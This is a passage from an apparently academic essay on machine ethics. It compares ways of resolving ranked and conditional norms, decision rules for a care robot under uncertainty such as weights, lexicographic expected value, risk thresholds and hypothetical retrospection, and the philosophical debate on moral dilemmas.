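One natural method is to apply the strongest triggered command first, then the next strongest, and so on. The mother's command isn't triggered at the start because the guest has not yet agreed to drink. The method therefore starts with the friend's command, which commits the guest to driving. It then applies the acquaintance's command, which commits him to drinking as well. This triggers the mother's command, but the method doesn't apply it because the guest is already committed to driving. He drinks and drives, which is the worst of the three results.

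Horty's definitions do better, but they still have the guest let down his best friend for the sake of an acquaintance. If he drinks, his mother's command is triggered and defeats his friend's. The only proper scenario contains the commands of the mother and the acquaintance, so he drinks and does not drive. He could have obeyed both his mother and his friend by driving sober. The friend's command never defeats the acquaintance's, because driving and drinking conflict only through the mother's command.

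Hansen's proposal, as Parent describes it, is to go down the ranking like the repaired filter and skip any command that the agent cannot obey along with those already kept. An agent obeys "if X, do Y" either by doing Y or by making sure that X is false. The guest keeps his mother's command, then his friend's, since he can obey both by staying sober. He cannot add the acquaintance's command, so he drops it. Violation lists lead to the same choice:

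| What the guest does | Commands broken | Violation list |
|---|---|---|
| Drives sober | The acquaintance's | (0, 0, 1) |
| Drinks and does not drive | The friend's | (0, 1, 0) |
| Drinks and drives | The mother's | (1, 0, 0) |

The agreement is no accident, since going down the ranks gives the same result as lexicographic comparison if every command has its own rank.

Parent objects that Hansen's procedure gives a strange result in another case. Someone should go to a birthday party and, if he goes, should tell the organisers that he is coming. The duty to tell them is stronger because they need to know the numbers, but he has no way to reach them. Hansen's procedure keeps the stronger duty, which he can obey only by staying at home, and drops the duty to go. Horty's theory and Parent's own both require him to go. That sounds more reasonable, but perhaps only because few people think that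 announcing one's arrival matters more than turning up. If the organisers had to order an exact number of seats on a small boat, staying at home would be the sensible choice.

Parent's medical example supports Hansen. A doctor has three rules, this time from the weakest to the strongest:

1. Postpone the chemotherapy.
2. Give the chemotherapy on schedule.
3. If you give it, use a drug to keep the patient's white blood cells at a safe level.

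The patient is allergic to the drug, so the doctor cannot follow the third rule, and Horty's theory excludes it as conflicted. The second rule then defeats the first, and the doctor gives a treatment that could lead to a fatal infection. Under both Hansen's procedure and Parent's own method, the doctor postpones the treatment.

Parent suggests that the theory goes wrong here because Horty treats reasons for action like reasons for belief. For example, students are usually adults, and adults usually have jobs. If a student turns out to be unemployed, people conclude that the student is an exception to the second generalisation and still believe that the student is an adult. That exception is harmless, but if the doctor cannot fulfil a safety duty, that is a good reason not to do what would trigger the duty.

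Parent's own method is less reliable than his example suggests, because it protects the patient only if the weakest of the three rules, the one about postponing, is present. The method collects the largest sets of rules whose requirements the agent can meet together, discards any set that requires strictly less than another, and uses the ranking to choose among the rest. Without the rule about postponing, the set containing only the safety rule would require nothing, since that rule applies only if the doctor gives the treatment. The method would discard this set and keep the rule about the schedule, so the doctor would have to give the treatment. Hansen's procedure drops the scheduled treatment with or without the weakest rule, which seems a good enough reason to accept an occasional odd verdict about a birthday party.

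Horty pointed out to Parent that his theory also gives the right answer if each conditional command is replaced by an unconditional command to make the whole conditional true. But this replacement has strange consequences in other cases. Suppose someone should wear a raincoat if it rains and his best suit if it doesn't, but the suit is at the laundry. The rewritten commands imply that he ought to wear the raincoat, even if he doesn't know whether it is raining.

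The party puzzle cannot arise for the courier, because the premises of its rules are always facts about the present, not actions it has yet to choose. This also means that nobody can give it a rule such as "if you cross the bridge, warn the people on it first".

### Three obligations of which only two can be met

The courier's definition of defeat compares only two rules at a time. It works in the bridge example, where two duties clash directly, but fails when three duties clash only as a group.

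In an example from Parent, Brown's company wants him to visit partners in London, Paris and Amsterdam, in that order of importance, but he has time for only two trips. He should obviously go to London and Paris. Under the courier's definitions, the London rule defeats neither of the others, because a trip to London doesn't rule out a trip to Paris or Amsterdam. The Paris rule doesn't defeat the Amsterdam rule either. Because no rule is defeated, the ranking has no effect, and any pair of trips forms a proper scenario.

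One of these pairs is Paris and Amsterdam. If Brown adopts it, the London rule is triggered but conflicted, because the two trips use up his time. The Paris and Amsterdam rules are both binding, so the pair contains exactly the rules that are binding when he adopts it. An agent that picks one of the three pairs with equal probability will leave out the most important trip a third of the time.

The courier's designers do not discuss such a case, but the result follows from their definitions and also applies to the moves in their system. Suppose moving left fulfils an agent's first and second duties, moving right fulfils the first and third, and staying idle fulfils the second and third. If the agent picks the scenario with the second and third duties, the permitted set contains only staying idle, so the filter forbids both moves that would fulfil the first and most important duty.

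If a judge corrects the agent by telling it that it should have fulfilled its first duty, the agent ranks that duty above the other two, where it already was, so it will make the same mistake again with the same probability.

Oddly, the definitions work better when Brown has fewer options. In the second part of Parent's example, Brown also cannot combine London with Paris, perhaps because of a strike. The London rule now defeats the Paris rule directly, and the only proper scenario has him going to London and Amsterdam, which is the correct result.

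Horty had already published a definition of defeat that avoids the problem. Horty (2007), in *Defaults with Priorities*, proposed amendments that Parent adopts, and they allow a group of rules to defeat a rule. A rule δ is defeated in a scenario S if the reasoner can do the following:

1. Find a set of triggered rules that are all stronger than δ.
2. Put them into S in place of some rules, possibly none, that are weaker than all of them.
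3. Arrive at a set whose conclusions are consistent with the facts and imply the opposite of δ's conclusion.

The scenario with Paris and Amsterdam is not proper. The London rule is stronger than the Amsterdam rule and can replace it, and the new set, London and Paris, is feasible and leaves no time for Amsterdam, so the Amsterdam rule is defeated. The scenario with London and Amsterdam fails in the same way when Paris replaces Amsterdam. The only proper scenario is London and Paris, because no rule is stronger than the London rule, and replacing Paris with London would leave only London, which does not rule out Paris.

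The refined definition therefore passes the test, but it does not solve the party puzzle. There, the friend's command could defeat the acquaintance's only by replacing it in a set that also contains the mother's command. The friend's command concludes "drive" and the mother's concludes "don't drive", so the new set is inconsistent. The acquaintance's command is therefore undefeated, and the guest still drinks and lets his friend down.

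The courier's logic comes from Horty's later book, also called *Reasons as Defaults*. Its first chapter gives a definition that the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls provisional, although Horty uses it for the rest of the book. A designer who borrows a definition from a theory of reasons should therefore test it with three rules as well as two.

For an agent like the courier, another repair takes less computation. The published algorithm tests every possible scenario, and with 30 rules there are more than a billion. Hansen's procedure goes through the triggered rules only once. It keeps each obligation that some move can fulfil together with those already kept. In the bridge example it keeps the rescue rule, and in Brown's case it keeps London and Paris. The procedure needs a complete ranking, but the courier's ranking has gaps wherever no judge has corrected it. The program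 could fill these gaps at random before each decision and still never drop a duty for a weaker one.

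## Uncertain facts: whether ranks should become weights

In the earlier case of the waiting request, the care robot must answer if the patient needs resuscitation (a 10 per cent chance) and must recharge if the room needs tidying (90 per cent). To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the battery principle covers only non-urgent tasks, so exactly one principle applies in each state. The two principles never conflict, but they don't determine what the robot should do when the task is uncertain.

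### Permission in every possible state, or in some

Write Ω(θ) for the set of world states that fit what the agent knows. Two simple rules turn permission in those states into permission for the agent:

Perm_all(θ) = ⋂ Perm(ω)
Perm_some(θ) = ⋃ Perm(ω)

Both rules range over every possible state ω in Ω(θ). The first allows the robot to do only what is permitted in all of them, and here no action is. The second allows whatever is permitted in at least one, so the robot may either answer or recharge. Neither rule uses the probabilities, so the results would be the same if the chance of an emergency were one in a million.

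The strict rule has the advantage that an agent following it never does anything forbidden. New information can also only add to the agent's options, because ruling out states leaves fewer sets in the intersection. Under the lenient rule, a robot may do anything that might be permitted, so new information can only remove options. This gives the robot's designers a reason to leave out a sensor.

Both rules also exclude sensible compromises. Suppose the robot can also call a nurse, who needs a few minutes to arrive. If the patient's heart has stopped, only answering is permitted, because the nurse would arrive too late to be the best help. If the room needs tidying, only recharging is permitted, because the nurse has more important work. Both rules therefore exclude calling her, since it is forbidden in both states. Yet with a 10 per cent chance of an emergency, calling her may well be the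 best option, because it avoids the worst results of the other two. An agent that is unsure of the facts can thus have good reason to do something it knows the objective principles forbid.

### Probability times weight

Baum and colleagues propose to replace the ranks with numbers when the facts are uncertain. For every possible state and every principle that applies in it, their program constructs an argument: this state obtains, so this principle applies, so these options are permitted. The strength of the argument is the probability of the state multiplied by the weight of the principle. The program then adds up the strengths of all the arguments that permit a given option φ:

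support(φ) = Σ P(ω | θ) · w(ψ),

where the sum runs over every possible state ω and every principle ψ that applies in ω and permits φ there. (In the full procedure, the program adds the option's expected utility before it chooses.)

The weights have to follow the ranking, so tied principles get the same weight and higher principles get more. Baum and colleagues give no figures. Two illustrative sets of weights give opposite results:

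| Weight of urgency | Weight of battery | Support for answering | Support for recharging | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.1 × 10 = 1.0 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | Answer |
| 5 | 1 | 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | Recharge |

Both sets put urgency first, so the ranking alone doesn't determine what the robot should do. Only the ratio of the weights matters. If urgency weighs r times as much as the battery, answering has more support whenever the probability of an emergency exceeds 1/(1 + r). This threshold is about 9.1 per cent for a ratio of 10 and 16.7 per cent for a ratio of 5.

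So in this case the weights serve the same purpose as the probability thresholds that Speith attaches to subjective principles. His threshold of 5 per cent corresponds to a weight ratio of 19, and one of 20 per cent to a ratio of 4. When there are many principles, weights require fewer numbers, because one weight for each principle sets the threshold for every pair. But someone still has to decide how many needless trips are as bad as one missed emergency.

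The sum also includes every principle that applies, whereas the deontic filter ignores everything below the highest applicable rank. If the designer extends the battery principle to emergencies, it applies in both states, and recharging has a support of 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.0. With weights of 10 and 1, the two options are then tied. Under the filter, the same change made no difference to an emergency, because urgency prevailed either way. Under the sum, enough minor principles could outweigh urgency even when the robot is certain that a patient is dying.

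Baum and colleagues accept that their method gives up hard guarantees. Nobody could prove in advance that the robot will attempt a rescue whenever there is the smallest hope, because a much more probable state can outweigh an emergency. They think this is acceptable in many settings but not for systems such as autonomous weapons. The robot can still explain its choice. It can report that there was one chance in ten of an emergency and that an emergency counts ten times as much as the battery, and a relative can dispute either number.

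Calling the nurse does no better under this method than before. No applicable principle permits it, so it has no support, and the program drops it before the final choice. The flaw is in how the program counts support, not in weighing itself. Each principle orders all the options, but only those at the top receive support. If an option in second place received 80 per cent of the principle's weight, calling the nurse would score 0.8 × (1.0 + 0.9) = 1.52 and win easily, but the designers would also have to justify the 80 per cent.

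### Strict ranks under risk

A designer who distrusts the weights may prefer to keep the ranking strict. The standard example in philosophy is that killing an innocent person is worse than giving any number of people a mild headache. Martin Smith notes in *How to Model Lexical Priority* that some philosophers consider this common sense. The claim is about outcomes that are certain, and critics argue that it fails when outcomes are uncertain.

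Assigning a death infinite negative value is the obvious way to give it strict priority, but this absurdly makes all options that risk a death equally good. In Smith's example, a patient will die without treatment, and a doctor can choose among three medicines. The chance of a fatal reaction is 20 per cent for the first, 1 per cent for the second and 1 in 100 million for the third. Any positive probability multiplied by an infinite negative value is still infinitely negative, so all three medicines have the same expected value as letting the patient die. All four options are therefore permitted. Smith calls this the *problem of permissiveness*.

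*Lexicographic expected value* solves this problem. Smith credits the solution to *Moral Priorities under Risk* (2018), an article by the philosopher Chad Lee-Stronach. Each outcome receives a list of numbers, one for each rank. The agent averages each position separately, weighting by probability, and then compares the resulting lists by their first position, using later positions only to break ties. If the first position counts deaths and the second headaches, a death is (1, 0) and a headache is (0, 1), and smaller numbers are better. The medicines have the lists (0.2, 0), (0.01, 0) and (0.00000001, 0), and no treatment has (1, 0), so the doctor must give the third medicine. The lists also rank two deaths as worse than one, which would be impossible if each death had infinite weight.

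These are violation lists again, but with expected breaches instead of actual ones. Answering has the list (0, 0.9) and recharging has (0.1, 0), so the robot must answer, and no weights are needed to decide this.

But if the chance of an emergency is only one in a million, the lists become (0, 0.999999) and (0.000001, 0), and the robot must still answer. Since almost any request could conceal an emergency, the robot would set off every time someone asked for a glass of water, and the battery principle would have no effect. This is the *problem of risk*. In Smith's example, strict priority forbids a short drive to buy painkillers for a friend because the drive has a 1 in 100 million chance of killing someone, however many headaches it would cure. (Smith gives the probability as 0.00000001 but mistakenly calls it 1 in 10 million.)

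Smith mentions that one could avoid this without lists by letting each further headache count for less. If the first counts for 1, the second for ½, the third for ¼ and so on, any number of headaches together counts for less than 2. A death that counts for 2 is then worse than all of them, but a 50 per cent risk of death is no worse than one certain headache. If a death counts for 2,000 instead, any risk of death above 0.1 per cent outweighs all possible headaches, while the drive counts for only 0.00002 in expectation. However, the eleventh person's headache then counts for only 1/1,024 as much as the first person's. Smith objects that this values different people's wellbeing differently, and it is hard to see how a hospital could defend it to the eleventh patient.

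### Two rights and a wrong

In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Jackson and Michael Smith (2006) argue that risk is a problem for theories with absolute prohibitions. In their example, a skier is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to stop him is to shoot him. It is unclear whether he is doing it on purpose. A theory that absolutely prohibits killing innocent people, and counts the skier as innocent unless he means to cause the avalanche, needs to specify how sure a rescuer must be of his intent before shooting.

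Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, extends the argument to every theory with strict priorities and finds three possible answers:

- *No risk is acceptable.* Then hardly anything is permitted. Whatever someone does, there is some chance that it breaks a promise he has forgotten.
- *Any risk short of certainty is acceptable if the benefit is large enough.* Then the prohibition never applies, because almost nothing is certain.
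- *Risks are acceptable up to a threshold.* Then two acts can each be permitted while doing both is forbidden.

Because the threshold looks like the natural compromise, most of the dispute is about its defect. Suppose the limit is 5 per cent, and two skiers, each with a 4 per cent chance of being innocent, threaten two separate groups. Shooting either is permitted, whatever happens to the other. But the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84 per cent, so shooting both is forbidden. This is the *agglomeration problem*. Huemer thinks this result violates an obvious principle: if it is right to do A whether or not one does B, and right to do B whether or not one does A, then it is right to do both. A bomb that is defused by cutting either of two wires, but explodes if both are cut, is not a counterexample, because cutting one wire makes it wrong to cut the other.

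Duties to act have the same problem in reverse. Suppose the urgency principle applies only above 5 per cent, and two requests each have a 4 per cent chance of being emergencies. Neither request alone justifies draining the battery. Together, they have a 7.84 per cent chance of including an emergency, so the robot must answer both.

One reply is to apply the limit to the total risk of all the agent's acts. Huemer tests this on criminal courts that are absolutely forbidden to punish the innocent. Suppose each convicted defendant has only a 0.005 per cent chance of being innocent, a thousandth of the 5 per cent limit. After 1,026 convictions, the chance that at least one was innocent passes 5 per cent, and the courts would have to close. It is also unclear whose acts belong in the total. If each juror has a personal risk allowance, a juror who has already convicted a doubtful defendant needs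 stronger evidence next time than one who has not. A manufacturer would have to decide whether a thousand care robots share one allowance or each have their own.

Another reply applies the limit to each possible victim separately. Courts impose only a small risk on any particular person, so they could stay open. But Huemer describes a soldier who can end a war, and save many more lives than he takes, in more than one way. He can shoot one man who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being a non-combatant, or he can let a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing its million innocent inhabitants. A limit of 10 per cent per person forbids shooting the man but allows destroying a city, because each inhabitant of the ten cities faces a risk of exactly 10 per cent.

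Huemer argues that the principle of double effect does not remove the problem of uncertainty. An agent might be certain of its own intentions, and a robot is perhaps better placed here than a person because its designers can inspect its goals, but the victim's innocence remains uncertain. A pilot who bombs a city to terrorise the enemy could claim that he never intended to harm *innocent* people, because his plan would have worked just as well if all the inhabitants had been soldiers. To condemn him, the ban must cover people he has good reason to think innocent. We must then decide how probable their innocence has to be, and the same three answers are available.

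Huemer concludes that the simplest solution is to give up strict priority. If a reason has weight W when it certainly applies, it has weight p × W when it applies with probability p. Baum and colleagues use this calculation, which has no agglomeration problem. If the benefit of shooting each skier exceeds 0.04W, the benefit of shooting both exceeds 0.08W. W can be very large, so that only extreme circumstances outweigh the reason.

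The argument is strong against thresholds, but it doesn't show that enough headaches could outweigh a death. Someone who finds that idea absurd has a reason to accept some awkwardness about repeated risks. Lee-Stronach has defended absolute constraints more generally, and argues in *Morality, Uncertainty* that the debate has conflated several types of non-consequentialist theory. The paper proves possibility and impossibility results that separate them.

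### Ignoring the smallest risks

The defence of strict ranks that Smith develops from Lee-Stronach's article adds a threshold to the lists. A risk below it is *de minimis*, too small to matter. The agent proceeds as follows:

1. For each option, drop every outcome whose probability is below the threshold.
2. Rescale the probabilities of the remaining outcomes so that they add up to 1.
3. Compute the lists and compare them from the top.

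With the threshold at 1 in 50 million, the drive to the pharmacy has the list (0, 0) and staying at home has (0, 1), so the drive is permitted. Smith doesn't say it is required, because he leaves open whether an agent may also consider the tiny risk.

Lee-Stronach would leave negligible outcomes out of the model from the start. Smith prefers to keep them in the model and ignore them only when computing the lists, because new evidence can make them important. Applied to the robot, his numbers give tidying a probability of 99 per cent, fetching water 0.99 per cent and resuscitation 0.01 per cent, with a threshold of 0.1 per cent. The robot therefore ignores resuscitation at first. If it then learns that the room is already tidy, the probability of resuscitation rises to 1 per cent, ten times the threshold, and the robot has to consider it, which it could not do if the model had left resuscitation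 out.

This handles the problem of risk, but it requires choosing another number, the threshold. As with Speith's thresholds, that choice can decide whether the robot answers or recharges. Both Lee-Stronach and Smith accept that the threshold can vary with the stakes and the time available. Using a threshold is not much of an improvement for a designer who kept strict ranks to avoid choosing weights.

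The result also depends on how finely the model divides the outcomes. An emergency might have 20 possible causes, each with a probability of 0.5 per cent. If the model lists them separately and the threshold is 1 per cent, the robot ignores all of them, although their combined probability is 10 per cent.

Smith sees a threat to the whole framework here. He imagines a pile of 100 million painkillers that look alike, one of which is poisoned (he prints 10 million, which doesn't match his probabilities). Giving one to a friend with a headache carries a negligible risk. But if a model lists a separate outcome for each pill, each outcome has a probability of 1 in 100 million and falls below the threshold. The model then discards every outcome, including the safe ones, and has no probabilities left to rescale.

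He solves this by defining negligible risks by how abnormal an outcome would be, not how improbable. A fatal crash on a short drive is abnormal because something has to go wrong. Picking the poisoned pill is no more abnormal than picking any other. This distinguishes the two cases, but a programmer would have to measure abnormality, and it isn't obvious how to do that for a cardiac arrest on a hospital ward.

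Judging each negligible risk separately still causes a problem when the risk is repeated. If 100 million people each make the drive to relieve one headache, every drive is permitted, yet the chance that at least one of them kills somebody is about 63 per cent, and the expected number of deaths is one. Permitting every drive therefore trades roughly one life for the relief of 100 million headaches, which strict priority was supposed to rule out.

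### Looking back from each possible future

In *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023) instead turn a procedure by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson into a program. Before deciding, the agent considers each possible outcome of a choice and checks whether it could still defend the choice if that outcome occurred. In Hansson's example, someone can have an apple or toss a coin for a holiday in Hawaii. If he tosses and loses, he has nothing, but he can say that he had a good chance of something far better than an apple. If he takes the apple, he has no such defence for missing the chance, so he should toss the coin.

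The program compares every future of one option with every future of the others. A future counts as unacceptable if, for some rival future, the answer to both of these questions is yes:

1. Did this future break a moral principle that the rival future did not?
2. Did this option have a greater probability of breaking that principle than the rival option?

An option is permitted if all its possible futures are acceptable. If no option meets this condition, the permitted option is the one whose acceptable futures have the highest total probability. At least one option is therefore always permitted.

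The test case is a university library system. A student logs on the night before an exam, and the system's records show that all the other students borrowed the same book. The system can recommend the book, which means using their data, or ignore it. If it recommends the book, the student has a 0.6 chance of using it. The chance of passing is 0.7 with the book and 0.3 without it, so the overall chance of passing is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54 if the system recommends the book, and 0.3 if it doesn't. The other students have a 0.05 chance of finding out.

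If only passing matters, the program recommends the book. It still recommends it if discovery is as bad as passing is good, since recommending has an expected value of 0.49 and ignoring the book has 0.3. If discovery is five times as bad, the value of recommending falls to 0.29, and the program ignores the book. The two values are then so close that the decision can depend on a rough guess about how upset the students would be.

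Kolker and colleagues then combine the value of passing with a ban on misusing data. Recommending the book breaks the ban in every future, so none of those futures is acceptable. If the program ignores the book, the student fails with a probability of 0.7 (misprinted as 0.3 in one place), which is also unacceptable. The probability of an acceptable future is therefore 0.3 for ignoring the book and 0 for recommending it, so the program ignores the book.

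For the care robot, the method gives one of two extreme results. If neither principle ranks above the other, the robot cannot justify recharging during an emergency or stranding itself to tidy a room. Answering leads to an acceptable future with probability 0.1 and recharging with probability 0.9, so the robot recharges. It would answer only if an emergency were more likely than not, as if the two principles had equal weights.

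The program does not rank its prohibitions, but it does allow ranked classes of utility, so the designer could put a missed emergency in the top class and a flat battery in a lower one. The stranded robot can then be defended on the ground that recharging had a greater chance of missing an emergency. This makes all the futures of answering acceptable, and the robot must answer however small that chance is. The problem of risk therefore returns, and Kolker and colleagues acknowledge it in the coin example, where their method would give up a lifetime's supply of apples for a minute chance of the holiday.

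The method is better at explaining than at settling priorities. It produces something like an ordinary argument, in which one side says that the robot should have done otherwise and the other replies that this would have been riskier. It also accepts verbal estimates, using a scale on which "almost certainly not" means 7 per cent, give or take 5. That is sensible given what people actually know, but under the weighing method such estimates can be too imprecise. With weights of 10 and 1, the robot should answer if the probability is above 9.1 per cent, which falls within the phrase's range of 2 to 12 per cent, so the estimate doesn't settle whether the robot should answer.

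The table sets out what each rule tells the robot at two different probabilities of an emergency.

| Rule | 1 in 10 | 1 in a million | What the rule gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted in every state | Nothing | Nothing | Liveness |
| Permitted in some state | Either | Either | Any influence of probability or rank |
| Weights of 10 and 1 | Answer | Recharge | Guarantees about the top principle |
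| Weights of 5 and 1 | Recharge | Recharge | Guarantees about the top principle |
| Lexicographic expected value | Answer | Answer | Nearly all influence of lower ranks |
| The same, ignoring risks below 1 in 100,000 | Answer | Recharge, and perhaps answer | Consistency over many small risks |
| Retrospection, principles side by side | Recharge | Recharge | The ranking |
| Retrospection, ranked classes of utility | Answer | Answer | Nearly all influence of lower ranks |

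Weights seem best for the care robot. The hospital has to decide how many wasted trips to accept for each emergency caught, and it is better to state that figure openly than to hide it in a threshold or in the way a model divides up the outcomes. The case for strict ranks is stronger where the top principle forbids something the agent can nearly always be sure of avoiding, such as entering a locked room.

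### Finding out first

All these rules treat the agent's ignorance as fixed, but sometimes the agent can learn more before it acts. Scherl and Levesque's extension of the *situation calculus*, a logic for describing how actions lead from one situation to another, can represent this. It adds a relation K(s′, s), which means that an agent in situation s considers s′ possible. The agent knows a fact if the fact holds in every situation the agent considers possible. In these terms, the strict rule permits an option only if the agent knows that it is permitted, and the lenient rule permits any option that the agent doesn't know to be forbidden.

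Some actions in this logic change only what the agent knows. Suppose a self-driving car cannot stop in time for a pedestrian ahead. It can go straight on and kill that person, or swerve left into a side road it cannot see, where two people are crossing. A car that relied on what it already knew might well swerve. If it first senses what is on the left, it rules out situations in which the side road is clear, and it can choose to go straight on. A planner that compares whole sequences of actions can determine that the car should sense first, because sensing and then choosing leads to a better result than swerving blindly.

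A logic of this kind represents which situations are possible but not how likely they are. Without sensing, a remote chance that someone is in the side road counts the same as a 50% chance, as it does under the strict and lenient rules. Adding probabilities would again require choosing between ranks and weights.

The care robot could use the same idea by looking through the patient's door with a camera, so patients couldn't exaggerate the urgency of a request. But the robot's principles would have to apply to plans. Neither principle permits looking as a single option, just as neither permits calling the nurse, because the urgency principle permits only answering and the battery principle permits only recharging. The plan "look, then answer if it is an emergency and recharge if it isn't" does what the principles require in both states, as long as the delay is harmless. It passes even the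 strict rule, and nobody has to choose a weight.

The plan works only if the robot can go to the door and still have enough charge to get back to the charging station. If it can't, then nine times out of ten it will strand itself for a tidying job. The hospital would then still have to decide how many times it would accept a flat battery in order to respond to one emergency.

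## When no action is permitted

An agent that is unsure of the facts may not know of any permitted option, and better information can sometimes fix that. It can't help an agent that already knows all the relevant facts and is still forbidden every option. If the urgency and battery principles are tied and the robot in room 1 must satisfy both, it has no permitted option, however much it learns about the patient. Philosophers disagree about whether morality ever forbids every option. Whether a machine can end up with no permitted option depends on how it computes its permitted set.

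### The dispute about moral dilemmas

*Moral Dilemmas and Comparative Conceptions of Morality* (Vallentyne, 1992) distinguishes two kinds of dilemma. In a *prohibition dilemma*, every feasible action is wrong, so the permitted set is empty. In an *obligation dilemma*, two feasible but incompatible actions are both obligatory.

Whether obligation dilemmas differ from prohibition dilemmas depends on the meaning of "obligatory". In a weak sense, an action is obligatory if all its alternatives are wrong. Answering and recharging are then both obligatory in room 1, because each is the only alternative to the other and both are wrong. Vallentyne prefers a stronger sense, in which an obligatory action must also be permitted. In that sense, neither action is obligatory. Obligation dilemmas are impossible, because each of two actions would have to be the only permitted one, but prohibition dilemmas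 remain possible. Vallentyne (1989) had already argued in *Two types of moral dilemmas* that the case against obligation dilemmas is much stronger than the case against prohibition dilemmas.

His example is a club whose rules absolutely forbid breaking a promise. A member who makes two conflicting promises will break the rules whatever she does, but the rules are not incoherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* discusses a test of consistency, proposed by the philosopher Ruth Marcus, that supports this. Rules are consistent if there is a possible world in which people could obey all of them in all circumstances. The club's rules pass because there could be a world in which nobody makes conflicting promises. The duties of a defence lawyer who must keep a client's secrets but also tell the court if the client lies under oath pass too, because the lawyer could always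 do both in a world without perjury.

As the encyclopedia notes, showing that the principles don't conflict in some possible world doesn't help a lawyer whose client has just lied. It is also too weak a test for a machine. The urgency and battery principles pass it, because a robot with a charging station in every room could always obey both. Liveness instead requires a permitted option in every state the robot can reach.

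Opponents of dilemmas usually try to derive a contradiction from them. One well-known argument has five premises:

1. The agent ought to do A.
2. The agent ought to do B.
3. The agent cannot do both.
4. If the agent ought to do A and ought to do B, it ought to do both (the *agglomeration principle*).
5. If the agent ought to do something, it can do it ("ought implies can").

The first, second and fourth premises imply that the agent ought to do both A and B. The fifth implies that it can do both, which contradicts the third. The argument also applies to room 1 if a ban on an action counts as an obligation to refrain from it. The robot ought to refrain from leaving and from stranding itself, but it can't do both.

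Supporters of dilemmas must therefore reject either agglomeration, as Bernard Williams and Bas van Fraassen did, or "ought implies can", as E. J. Lemmon and Roger Trigg did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a different argument as harder to resist. It assumes that no action is both obligatory and forbidden, and that whatever an obligatory action brings about is also obligatory. Because doing B means not doing A, an obligation to do B implies an obligation not to do A. But the agent also ought to do A, so A is both obligatory and forbidden. Most supporters accept the first assumption, so they commonly reject the second.

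Opponents still have to say what someone should do when neither duty outweighs the other. Brink (1994), in *Moral conflict and its structure*, holds that the person is then obligated only to satisfy one duty or the other. This sounds right if two people are drowning and a rescuer can reach only one, since few people would say that the rescuer does wrong whichever person he saves.

In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi concentration camp makes Sophie choose which of her two children will be killed, and says both will die if she refuses. Ranking the principles doesn't help, because the same principle tells her to save each child. Some philosophers who think moral dilemmas exist accept Brink's kind of answer for conflicting obligations but find it less plausible for cases like this, in which every option seems forbidden.

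Williams and Marcus also appealed to guilt. Sophie would feel guilty whichever child she saved, and we would think something was wrong with her if she didn't. If guilt is appropriate only after wrongdoing, she must have done wrong either way. Opponents reply that regret can be just as painful without implying wrongdoing. An army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg with too little anaesthetic may deeply regret the pain but rightly believe that she did nothing wrong. Insisting that Sophie should feel guilt and not regret assumes that she did wrong, which is the point in dispute.

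Alan Donagan accepted absolute moral rules but denied that they lead to dilemmas for people who have done nothing wrong. He thought that each rule contains unstated conditions that account for its apparent exceptions. Baum and colleagues similarly limit the battery principle to low-priority tasks, which prevents it from conflicting with the urgency principle. Donagan allowed that people can create dilemmas through their own wrongdoing, for example by knowingly making conflicting promises. Others who deny that moral dilemmas exist reject even this exception, because someone who has done wrong still needs to know what to do next. A robot that has promised to visit two patients at once also needs to know what to do next.

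Vallentyne traces the dispute to two ways of deciding whether an action is good enough. A *comparative* standard, such as being at least as good as half the alternatives, always permits at least one action, while a *non-comparative* standard, such as breaking no promise, may permit none. Earl Conee argued that dilemmas are impossible because an obligatory action must be part of every morally best life the agent could lead, and two incompatible actions cannot both be part of every such life. Vallentyne replies that this assumes a comparative standard, which supporters of dilemmas typically reject. Logic alone cannot settle which standard is correct, because that is a moral question, but it can determine when a designer's chosen method permits no action.

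### When each method leaves something permitted

Baum and colleagues observe that liveness requires tied principles to be compatible, but leave an exact treatment to future research. The conditions and proofs below, which assume that the agent has at least one option, do not come from their work or from the designers of the other methods.

The original deontic filter returns the options that all the highest-ranked applicable principles permit, so something is permitted exactly when at least one option satisfies all of them. If no principles tie in rank, the filter uses only one principle, so some option is permitted as long as each principle on its own always permits at least one.

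In Baum and colleagues' formal version, each principle ranks the options and permits those at the top. If there are finitely many options, the ranking always has a top, so each principle permits at least one. A principle about protecting one's children would rank Sophie's two choices equally and above refusing to choose, so it would permit either. This version therefore builds in a comparative standard. A principle that lists its permitted options directly can be non-comparative. For example, a principle that permits only options under which both children live would permit nothing in Sophie's case.

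When principles share a rank, checking them in pairs does not guarantee that some action is permitted. Suppose one principle permits only x and y, another only y and z, and a third only x and z. Any two of them share a permitted option, but no option is permitted by all three. A designer therefore has to check the whole rank together, in every world state where it is the highest that applies. The repaired filter doesn't need this check because it skips any rank that would leave no options.

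With violation lists, at least one option is always permitted if there are finitely many options. We can find one by starting with any option and repeatedly moving to one that beats it, until nothing beats the current option. The comparison is transitive and no option beats itself, so this process can't return to an earlier option and must stop. Without transitivity, there may be no permitted option. When differences of less than 10 counted as ties, each of three options lost to another, so none was permitted.

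An infinite set of options can leave no action permitted if the lists measure harm, but not if they only count breaches. Suppose a robot can repeat a diagnostic test any number of times before treating a patient. After n tests, the expected harm from a wrong treatment is 1/n, while the harm from never treating the patient is 2. One more test always lowers the expected harm, so no option is best and the permitted set is empty. In deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, the *limit assumption* rules out such cases by requiring that there is always a best option.

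One definition of obligation avoids this assumption by holding that an agent ought to do A if some way of doing A is better than every way of not doing it. The robot then ought to reduce the harm below 1/10, because eleven tests are better than any course that leaves a harm of 1/10 or more. By the same reasoning, it ought to reduce the harm below 1/100, below 1/1,000 and so on. It can meet any one of these obligations, but it still has no option that meets them all.

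A programmer can avoid the problem by permitting every option whose harm is within a fixed distance of the lower bound. Here the lower bound is zero, so a tolerance of 0.01 permits any number of tests from 100 upwards. This rule cannot produce a cycle, because the program compares every option with the same bound rather than with each other. In practice, tests also take time. If each test adds 0.01 of harm through delay, the total harm is 1/n + n/100, which is smallest at ten tests.

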